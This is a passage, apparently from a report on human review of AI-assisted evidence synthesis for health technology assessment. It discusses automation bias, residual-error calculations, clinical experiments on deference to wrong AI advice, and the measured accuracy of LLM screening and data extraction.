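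Using two reviewers does not guarantee this kind of independence. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, two raters assessed trial records independently of each other, but each read the text next to an LLM's evaluation of it. With more than 110,000 evaluations to review, the team considered a fully masked assessment impractical, and it acknowledges that both raters may have deferred to the LLM. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had not seen the LLM's answer. (How often reviewers defer in this way is a question for experiments.)

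Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject an output. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which seem to let a person intervene but make no real difference. An HTA reviewer has a pseudo-option if the modelling team has already locked the economic model with 0.72 in it, and the reviewer's comment goes into a log that nobody reads before the deadline. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study based on the discharge of newborns from hospital, found that staff could recognise and report a problem without gaining any control over the final decision.

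These six conditions omit fitting intentions, the fourth item on Sterz and colleagues' list, which is a real gap for HTA. A reviewer can meet all six and still be slower to question a favourable error than an unfavourable one. The company's reviewer works for the organisation that benefits if 0.72 stays in, because the lower number makes the tablet look better. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also check that the software ranking them is fair. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the check to someone outside the product team, and the EAG's independence provides some protection later.

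### How many errors remain

Even a well-equipped reviewer will miss some errors. Where there is a fixed target, a simple formula gives the number that remain after review:

residual errors = N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

Here N is the number of items, e is the share the AI got wrong, d is the detection rate (assuming the reviewer corrects every error found), and f is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly changes. The first term counts the errors the reviewer missed, and the second counts the errors the reviewer introduced.

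If an AI extracts 2,000 values with an error rate of 5%, 100 values are wrong. A reviewer who detects 90% of these errors leaves 10, and one who detects 40% leaves 60, assuming neither changes a correct value. If the reviewer with the 90% detection rate instead wrongly changes 0.5% of the 1,900 correct values, this adds about 10 new errors, for a total of about 20.

Review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of the AI's correct outputs. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, review helps as long as reviewers find and correct more than 9.5% of those errors. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5%, they would have to find and correct 99.5% of the errors just to break even. As the tools improve, companies will therefore have more reason to prevent wrong changes by making reviewers cite the source for every change.

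An AI error rate of 5% may be optimistic for health economics. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study of one tool, reports that on average 13.35% of extractions were incorrect. The figure was 25.37% for cost outcomes, which papers report inconsistently. At an error rate of 13.35%, the 2,000 values would contain 267 errors, and a reviewer who caught 90% of them would miss about 27.

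The formula can also help examine claims about a system with human review. Across all confidence levels, Ren and colleagues' system got 114 of 804 entries wrong by a strict standard, which required the estimate and both confidence limits to match the paper exactly. Their rules would flag 93 of those errors for human review because the system had low or medium confidence or the source was risky. They report that review raises accuracy to 97%, leaving 21 errors, but this assumes that reviewers correct every flagged error and introduce none, which the team did not measure. If reviewers corrected 60% of the flagged errors, about 37 flagged and 21 unflagged errors would remain, and accuracy would be about 93%.

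An average detection rate can also fail to show which kinds of errors remain. Suppose that 70 of the 100 errors in the earlier example are obvious slips and the other 30 are real numbers from the wrong analysis. If the reviewer finds 95% of the slips and 20% of the wrong-analysis errors, about 28 errors remain, and 24 of them are from the wrong analysis. The overall detection rate is 72.5%, but most of the remaining errors would also pass a second quick check.

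The formula does not apply to judgements. Until someone sets a rule for borderline studies, there is no agreed count of errors for a reviewer to reduce.

### Is human oversight only symbolic?

A stronger criticism is that human oversight in healthcare works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", as Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. They give three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can miss harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. And clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning AI output properly. The viewpoint concerns clinical care, and some of its reasons apply to HTA more than others.

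The argument about working conditions applies in part to HTA. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid nodule is a benign cyst when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The doctor has to decide without knowing which is right, and overriding the tool means extra documentation and possible liability. An HTA reviewer is in a better position. The trial paper usually contains the answer, no patient is waiting, and a reviewer who changes 0.72 to 0.83 can cite the table that supports the change. The pressure in HTA comes more from volume and deadlines. A company can plan for both, so it has less excuse than an overstretched clinic for a review that allows 29 seconds per value.

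Inequity at scale is, if anything, a greater concern in HTA than in clinical care, because a funding decision affects every eligible patient in the health system. If the tablet's trials enrolled few patients over 80, a reviewer can confirm every extracted number and the committee will still know little about that group. Human extraction has the same limitation. AI could make inequity worse if many companies used the same model for screening and it tended to miss the same kinds of study, such as small studies of quality of life in particular groups. This is plausible, but the viewpoint's argument is about clinical care and does not establish it for HTA.

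The objection to a single neutral reviewer has less force in HTA, which already uses double review, an external group and a committee that hears from patients. But patient experts usually see the evidence only after others have chosen the outcomes and written the summaries. Their absence from those earlier steps has little effect on whether someone catches the 0.72 error, but a much larger effect on judgements about which outcomes matter.

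Abulibdeh and colleagues also object that current governance places responsibility on individual clinicians and obscures the role of institutions. They propose shifting liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems. HTA is closer to the first proposal than clinical care is, because the submitting company is already accountable for its evidence.

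One reply to the viewpoint is that an imperfect check is still better than none. A reviewer who finds 40 of 100 errors still removes those 40. Human work without AI is also imperfect. The *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025), from Cochrane and three other organisations, cites an estimated 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone will exclude a relevant study. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, from Cochrane's group on faster forms of review, expects an increase in fully automated reviews that look sound but lack critical evaluation, and argues that they could become a flood without human oversight. Removing a check because it is weak would make this problem worse.

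A human check does not by itself establish who is responsible for AI output. Cochrane and its partners hold the people who produce a review ultimately responsible for it, including for the decision to use AI. That responsibility exists whether or not anyone checks the output, as does accountability under NICE's rule. For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible only if they had enough power, knowledge and self-control to have acted differently. An analyst who had 29 seconds and no access to the full paper does not meet that standard, even if they signed the form. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, likewise cautions regulators against assigning responsibility simply by adding a signature at the end.

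Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who expect to explain themselves may pay closer attention. They also see a risk that reviewers will let a doubtful output stand if every override requires a report. A company could avoid this by asking for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the output, at least for the values that most affect the model's results.

The reply also depends on nobody checking less because a review has taken place. Suppose that an EAG with no prior review to rely on would find half of 100 errors and leave 50. If the company's reviewer first removes 40 and the EAG then finds half of the rest, only 30 remain. But if the EAG checks less carefully because it has been told that a person reviewed the output, and finds only 10% of the remaining 60, the committee receives 54 errors, four more than with no company review.

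## Do reviewers defer to AI output when it is wrong?

In experiments, clinicians often follow incorrect AI advice, and even very experienced ones sometimes do. There is much less evidence on people who review literature or economic models. The clinical experiments can therefore show how deference arises and what might reduce it, but an HTA body cannot use them to estimate how many errors its own reviewers would miss.

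### How automation bias works

Automation bias leads to two types of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, such as approving the interim hazard ratio of 0.72 for the heart-failure tablet. An error of omission is missing something that the system did not point out. For example, a reviewer who checked only the boxes the LLM had filled in would miss a serious side effect that it had left off the extraction form.

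Both mistakes start with limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention, and concluded that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot else to think about. A reviewer with 400 values to check and a report due on Friday has to choose where to look closely, and a completed entry with a plausible number seems a safe place to save time.

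How closely reviewers check AI output also depends on how much they trust it. In *Check the box!*, an experiment on software that helps select job applicants, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) argue that people who do not know how reliable a system is may overestimate it and accept its answers as a shortcut. LLMs may encourage this because they explain their answers fluently, and Okumura notes that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

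According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, users also defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate. A reviewer can compare one number with a table in a minute or two, but working out whether an LLM chose a suitable curve for long-term survival could take an afternoon.

Kupfer and colleagues point out that people sometimes look up the relevant information and still follow the wrong advice. The reviewer who finds 0.72 in the trial paper and stops reading has deferred to the AI in roughly this way.

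People also defer to other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Reviewers at a company would therefore still tend to defer if a respected colleague wrote the drafts instead of an LLM, although there might be fewer errors to find.

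### Why a better tool may get weaker checks

Each correct entry gives the reviewer a little more reason to trust the next one. If an LLM gets 5% of values wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 values properly will almost certainly find an error, because the chance that all 100 are right is about 0.6%. At an error rate of 0.5%, that chance is about 61%. A conscientious reviewer could spend several hours checking, find nothing and conclude that the work was unnecessary.

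Reviewers also spend more time finding each error when errors are rarer. If checking a value takes two minutes, a reviewer who catches every error finds one every 40 minutes at the higher error rate and one every 6 hours and 40 minutes at the lower rate.

Some indirect evidence comes from experiments on industrial process control, cited by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who had seen the system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. It seems likely that people who rarely see a failure check less.

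Reviewers can detect a smaller share of errors and still leave fewer in the evidence if the LLM makes fewer to begin with. In the earlier example of 2,000 values with 100 errors, a reviewer who finds 80% of the errors leaves 20. If a new version of the LLM gets only 2% of the values wrong, there are 40 errors to find. The reviewer then leaves 16 if their detection rate falls to 60%, but 24 if it falls to 40%. The new version leaves fewer errors than the old one only if the reviewer still finds more than 50% of them.

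A company that upgrades to a more accurate tool would therefore have to measure the detection rate again, because the rate it measured with the older tool may no longer apply.

### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers supplied wrong suggestions for 12 of the remaining 40 mammograms.

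| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the suspicion of cancer.

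The table compares wrong advice with correct advice. It can't show how wrong advice compares with no advice because, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, the researchers had no results for the radiologists reading without AI. Correct suggestions may well have raised the scores in the middle column, so a radiologist working alone might have scored somewhere between the two figures.

Sánchez adds that the AI system was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the answers, and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The high error rate could have distorted the result in either direction. For example, it gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious than they would have in practice, where they might follow a rare error even more readily. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but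 gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without it. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the false mark. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Thirty readings per group is a small sample, but the result suggests that substantial expertise can protect against some wrong suggestions, which makes it more important for NICE to say what it means by a "capable" person.

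Reviewers can defer heavily to wrong advice and still do better with AI than without it. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would rate 70% of mammograms correctly when working alone (a figure invented for this example), and otherwise performs as in the table. If 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong, the radiologist's overall accuracy with AI is

0.95 × 79.7% + 0.05 × 19.8% ≈ 77%.

That is better than 70%. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment's main set, accuracy is about 62%, which is worse. The AI helps on average if fewer than about 16% of its suggestions are wrong. This assumes that radiologists respond to wrong suggestions in the same way when errors are rarer, which may be too optimistic. Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, although some matter more than others.

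### Findings that the software missed

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on errors of omission that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they used a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

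The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the tool had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, and each fixation was about 0.02 seconds shorter with AI. These changes are tiny compared with the drop in sensitivity, so the readers were probably still looking. They may have seen something odd but been less willing to act on it when the tool had marked nothing.

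False marks did less harm. In another 14 cases, the tool marked an area that was not cancer, and readers correctly cleared more of these cases with AI (39%) than without it (21%). This differs from the result for inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study, and it may depend on how easily people can see that a mark is wrong. The Nottingham team suggests that vendors should concentrate on reducing missed cancers because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. But the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

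Sánchez treats the result as an early signal because the study was small and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

The closest equivalent in HTA is a relevant study that screening software has excluded. Suppose a tool rejects 4,800 of the 5,000 abstracts in the heart-failure review, and 10 of the rejected ones are relevant. A reviewer checking the rejected abstracts has to read an average of 480 to find each mistake, with nothing to indicate which deserve a closer look. If the company sets the tool to keep more doubtful studies, reviewers will have more irrelevant abstracts to read, but they will see the doubtful studies that the tool would otherwise have excluded.

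### Wrong advice from LLMs

An LLM can support a wrong answer with a paragraph of plausible reasoning, so trials of LLM advice are somewhat closer to HTA work than trials of image-reading software. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

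Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, according to the preprint. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

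Three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so if the scores average over all six cases, the loss on the other three was probably larger than 14 points. Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it.

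People can also rely on an LLM too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. One explanation the trial's researchers proposed is that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

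A measure that makes reviewers suspicious of every AI output could therefore do harm. A useful measure helps reviewers both reject wrong outputs and keep correct ones.

### Does this apply to evidence reviewers?

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026, *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*) built CoSLR, an LLM system for literature reviews, and surveyed 63 people who had tried it. At mandatory checkpoints, the user approves the search strategy, selects the papers and validates the final report. After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking", from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Twenty-two chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

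Islam and colleagues conclude that roughly a third of the participants would let unverified text stand. This goes further than the survey question, which was about trust, and the team did not observe whether anyone checked anything. The survey also did not compare each participant's trust with the accuracy of the summaries they saw, so it cannot show whether the high ratings were justified. The participants came mainly from software engineering, did not need experience of systematic reviews and never completed a full one. An analyst whose company could lose a funding decision over a bad extraction might answer quite differently.

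In the survey, people who expected the system to save more time tended to trust its output more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). Twelve of the 40 participants who identified as researchers gave a trust rating of 4 or 5, compared with 10 of the 23 others, but the sample was too small to show that research experience makes a difference.

Islam and colleagues point out that a CoSLR user can in principle pass each checkpoint with a single confirmation, so the record may show only that the user reached that step. This would be a weakness even if all 63 participants had said they distrusted the system.

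Researchers could measure deference directly by planting known errors in extraction forms or economic models and counting how many the reviewers found. The trials described above used errors planted in mammograms or in advice about patients. Whether their results apply to HTA depends largely on how similar the checking tasks are.

There are good reasons to expect less deference in HTA. The reviewer can settle most factual questions by checking the trial paper, whereas a radiologist has to interpret the image. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most when people can check its output with little effort, and helps less when checking takes much the same reasoning as working out the answer independently. Comparing an extracted hazard ratio with a table takes little effort. The HTA reviewer can also come back to a difficult entry the next day or ask a colleague about it.

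These advantages help only if the company allows time to use them. The readers in the Nottingham experiment typically took about half a minute per case. The analyst in the earlier example had 29 seconds per value, which leaves little chance to read the trial paper.

The work is also repetitive, and reviewers get poor feedback. An HTA reviewer who approves a number from the wrong analysis may never find out, whereas a radiologist may eventually hear about a missed cancer. HTA reviewers therefore have little chance to learn where the LLM tends to go wrong.

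Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if both reviewers see the AI's answer. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals. This finding supports the earlier concern about the two raters of trial records who had both read an LLM's evaluation.

The clinical findings probably apply best to HTA tasks in which the source does not settle the question, such as choosing a survival curve or deciding whether two trial populations are similar enough to compare. They also give reason to worry about omissions, because a reviewer working through a completed form has no entry to prompt a search for what is missing. They are a poorer guide to how often a reviewer with enough time would miss a single wrong number, so using a percentage from a mammography experiment as the detection rate when calculating residual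 errors in HTA would be a mistake.

### What reduces deference?

**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer.** In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Islam and colleagues, interfaces that made people think before accepting a recommendation reduced over-reliance, but users rated them as less useful than quicker ones. A company that introduces such a step should expect complaints and possibly attempts to get around it.

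*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians and a customised version of GPT, compared using the AI as a first opinion with using it as a second opinion. Clinicians who used it as a first opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher on diagnosis than those who had only conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference of about 3 points between the two orders could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). It is also a difference in overall accuracy, so it does not show which order better protects clinicians when the advice is wrong.

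In HTA, this step takes almost as much work as extracting the data by hand, so a company would probably use it only for the few inputs that determine the ICER.

**Links to source passages** make checking easier, and several CoSLR users asked for clearer ones. Sánchez also cites a review of safeguards for patient-facing LLMs that favors answers tied to identified sources over answers with only a written justification. If people defer more when checking is hard, links should reduce deference, but this is inferred from the mechanism and doesn't provide an effect size.

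A link can also make a mistake seem right, because it takes the reviewer to the passage the LLM used. For the tablet, that passage is the interim analysis, where 0.72 looks correct. Links should help reviewers catch invented figures, but they should help much less with real figures from the wrong analysis, and they cannot lead reviewers to a result the LLM left out.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of AI output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanation methods produce an approximation after the prediction and do not reproduce how the model reached it. For example, an LLM might add a note that 0.72 is the trial's main result. The note would make the entry more convincing, but the reviewer would still have to read the trial paper to check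 whether it was true.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, provides the most direct evidence that a measure against deference can work. It reports a trial of warnings in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light from the average of three LLMs from different families. The group that saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

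The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. Because the doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial cannot show which of them helped. A company that copied the method would have to run several models on every item. It would also get a false green light whenever the models made the same mistake, for instance if all three took the first hazard ratio in the paper.

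A false warning can also mislead reviewers. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same student paper with an invented report on how much of it AI had written. Teachers who were told 87% gave the paper lower marks than those who were told 7%. The experiment used only one paper and two extreme figures, but it shows that a warning can change how people judge the same work. In an HTA review, a false warning could lead someone to change a value that was already right.

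A general warning is easy to give. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who had been told about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more intensively. People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this was only a correlation, and careful people may simply do both.

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. Because they were all trained, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The process-control experiments already mentioned give more support to training in which people experience the system's failures. A company could do this cheaply by using errors its own reviewers have caught as practice material. It would need to keep adding new ones, since an updated tool may fail in different places.

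The results on accountability conflict. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research in which people who were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In their own experiment, however, participants told they were responsible for the decision did not check more intensively. According to the radiology society RSNA, Dratsch suggested making users feel accountable, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

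The HTA bodies' rules on accountability therefore give little assurance that the analyst who approved a number looked at it any more carefully.

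## How well does human checking of AI-assisted literature reviews work?

The errors a reviewer can find depend on what they compare the AI's output with. A reviewer who compares an extraction form with the trial paper can find a wrong hazard ratio, but not a trial that the screening tool rejected, because that trial has no form. The table lists the comparison each step needs and the errors that would remain hidden.

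| Step | Typical AI error | What the reviewer compares | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Omits a search term | The search string with the protocol; its results with a list of known studies | Relevant studies missing from both the results and the list |
| Screening | Rejects a relevant study | Rejected records with the eligibility criteria | Mistakes among records that nobody reread |
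| Data extraction | Omits a value, or takes one from the wrong analysis | The form with the full paper and its supplements | Results that the paper does not report |
| Risk of bias | Treats partial reporting as complete | Each rating with the paper's methods and the trial protocol | Flaws that neither document mentions |
| Written synthesis | Claims more than the data support | Each sentence with the evidence table | Errors already in the table |

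### Search

Drugs usually have a code name before they have a proper one, so early trials of the heart-failure tablet might appear only under its code. If an LLM leaves the code out of a search string, the search will still return hundreds of records. An information specialist who compares the string with the protocol may notice the omission. The team can also test whether the search retrieves studies it already knows are relevant.

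The usefulness of that test depends on where the known studies came from. If the team found them by searching for the tablet's current name, the new string will retrieve all of them and still miss the early trials. A list from clinical experts, trial registers or older reviews makes a harder test. The manufacturer should have a complete list of its own trials but has none for rival drugs, so missing trials of those drugs are more likely to go unnoticed.

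Evaluations of AI-assisted reviews often start after the literature search. For example, the 2026 case study *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* reused the search results of an earlier review, so any gap in that search would have affected both reviews equally.

### Screening

People will notice a screening tool's wrong inclusions when they read the full texts, but its wrong exclusions stay hidden unless somebody goes through the rejected records. (How many records to sample is a separate question.)

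The case study shows that visible corrections can be misleading. The team used Nested Knowledge, a commercial platform, to repeat a finished review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. Some team members worked for the drug company Astellas, which sponsored the study. People screened 52 abstracts to train the tool, which then replaced one of the two human screeners for the other 1,307. A person still screened every record, and staff settled any conflicts. Staff rejected 192 of the 251 abstracts the tool kept. Anyone who saw only those corrections might conclude that the human check was working very well.

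But the team took only 85 records forward to full-text reading, compared with 89 in the traditional review. The paper attributes the difference to four eligible abstracts that the tool had not included. A person had also screened every record but evidently did not catch these four. The team could count them only because other people had already done the whole review by hand.

The full-text stage went much worse. Nested Knowledge had no function for it at the time, so the team asked the tool to find each element of the review question in each paper, and excluded any paper in which it didn't find them all. This left 17 papers, all of which, by the paper's count, were among the 61 in the traditional review. A reviewer who checked only those 17 would have found no mistakes, even though 44 relevant papers were missing. The team blames its workaround for much of the shortfall, and a purpose-built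 tool could do far better, but checking only the included papers still wouldn't show whether relevant ones had been excluded.

*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?*, a preprint on a two-year research programme, reports better results from LLM systems tested against completed human reviews. On 20,594 titles and abstracts, what it calls practical sensitivity ranged from 89% to 98%. If the heart-failure review had 50 relevant abstracts, a tool in that range would miss one to six.

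For full texts, the programme tuned its systems to keep almost every relevant paper. Sensitivity was at least 99%, but the systems correctly rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant papers, so people would still have to read and discard the rest. The reported accuracy was higher, at 75% to 93%, because most papers at this stage were relevant. For example, if 80 of 100 papers are relevant, a tool that keeps all 100 is 80% accurate even though it doesn't reduce the amount of reading.

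These figures also depend on the accuracy of the people who set the benchmark. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) measures how often pairs of screeners wrongly include or exclude a record, because studies of automation usually treat the pair's decisions as the gold standard. If both screeners miss a relevant study and the tool keeps it, the benchmark counts the tool's correct decision as an error.

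### Data extraction: how good is the AI's first draft?

A reviewer has to check each entry in the extraction form against the paper to find wrong entries, and read the paper to find data missing from the form.

Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Elicit, an AI research tool, on 30 papers from three reviews. The tools gave incorrect values in 7 of 180 extractions. Five of the seven included a value that appeared nowhere in the paper, an error that a text search of the PDF would expose. Others put a real value under the wrong label, which the reviewer would have to check against the table headings, or used the wrong numbers in a calculation, which the reviewer would have to redo. Omissions were more common, affecting 17 extractions, and searching the paper for the values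 on the form would not have exposed any of them.

The pancreatic cancer study found many more errors. On average, the tool extracted 72.9% of items correctly, with a range of 58% to 88%. Of all items, 13.4% were wrong, 7.9% were missing and 5.3% were incomplete. Cost items were wrong more often, at 25.4%. Among patient characteristics, 17.9% were missing and 8.9% were wrong. A reviewer of that tool's work should therefore check the extracted cost figures for errors and look for missing patient characteristics.

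Several other studies report much higher accuracy. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* compared ChatGPT with human reviewers. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, researchers from the drug company Merck and elsewhere tested their own platform on a review of the cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal vaccines. The two-year programme covered 51,352 data points from clinical trials and studies of routine care.

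| Study | Result for extraction | How the study counted |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* | 73% accuracy | Missing and incomplete items count against the tool |
| *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* | 86% accuracy | Comparison with expert researchers |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues | 92% recall for Elicit, 89% for ChatGPT | One missing data point still counts as a success |
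| *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* | 92% agreement, 5% errors | Comparison with human reviewers |
| *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* | Median accuracy 100% | Omissions counted separately, with a median completeness of 92% |

The results differ partly because the studies used different scoring rules. If the pancreatic cancer study had also excluded missing and incomplete items, its accuracy would have been about 85% (72.9 ÷ (72.9 + 13.4)). Helms Andersen and colleagues did not penalize a single missing data point because the human extractor would already have it. Without that allowance, Elicit's score falls from 92% to 89% and ChatGPT's from 89% to 84%.

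Accuracy depends at least as much on which data item is being extracted. Elicit found all the relevant study design data in every paper, but both tools did worse on the item specific to each review's main outcome (77% for Elicit and 80% for ChatGPT). *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* (2025) reports 83.7% accuracy for intervention details and 71.6% for outcomes, mainly because Claude missed more of the outcome data, which are the data most needed for an economic model.

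A test can also leave out the difficult items. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, reported perfect extraction in a randomised trial. Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, objected that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It filled in fields such as time, place and category that a reader could easily find in the abstract, and none explicitly required an effect estimate or a denominator. For the heart-failure tablet, a tool could score 100% on such a test without extracting a hazard ratio.

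Some errors arise before the LLM interprets anything, when software converts a PDF into text, so reviewers should be especially careful with tables that run over two pages or have merged columns. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, Claude 2 and GPT-4 extracted 98.7% and 100% of items correctly when the researchers gave them selected text from the papers. Good results also seem possible for economic studies, since the Merck platform reached 86% on cost-effectiveness studies, although those may report costs more consistently than the observational studies in the pancreatic cancer review.

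The reference standard can raise or lower the figure. The pancreatic cancer team checked the AI's values against the earlier review's extraction table, so a mistake in that table could have counted against the tool. Gartlehner (2024), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, described a pilot in which Claude exposed 21 minor human errors in a reference set of 160 items, including a standard deviation typed as 1.1 where the paper gave 11.1. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a more recent test of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, used a reference that two medical students had compiled and a surgical resident had verified. That arrangement is common in real reviews, but it falls short of a gold standard.

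*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that most evaluations have covered a single model, a small dataset or a single run, and that several let LLMs grade their own output. A single run may not show where errors will occur in later runs. When Gartlehner's team repeated its pilot four weeks later, the error rate was similar (3.1%, compared with 3.7%), but all except one of the errors affected different variables. A company therefore could not safely check only the fields that contained errors in its own pilot.

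### How accurate are people without AI?

Gartlehner cites an estimate that up to 63% of the studies in systematic reviews have at least one extraction error. The share of individual values that are wrong can be much lower. For example, if an extractor has a 5% chance of getting each item wrong, independently of the others, about 64% of 20-item forms will contain an error (1 − 0.95²⁰). The trial of double extraction described earlier also counted errors by study, so the same caution applies to its results.

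*A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* summarises earlier research that found errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews, and error rates as high as 31% overall and 77% for outcomes. Definitions of error varied and often included omissions. More experienced reviewers apparently did no better. Where researchers examined the effect of errors on key results, it was not statistically significant.

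How two people divide data extraction affects how many errors they make. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes an experiment on 30 trials that compared independent extraction by two people with extraction by one person and verification by another. Independent extraction reduced the error rate by 21.7 percentage points but took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled results of six meta-analyses hardly changed, which is reassuring, but an economic model may take a cost or a utility from a single paper, with no other studies to reduce the effect of an error.

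It is more realistic to compare an LLM with the people who would otherwise extract the data than with a perfect extractor, although human errors don't excuse the LLM's. In *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, Elicit was 81.4% accurate and the human reviewers were 86.7% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

### AI with a human check against people alone

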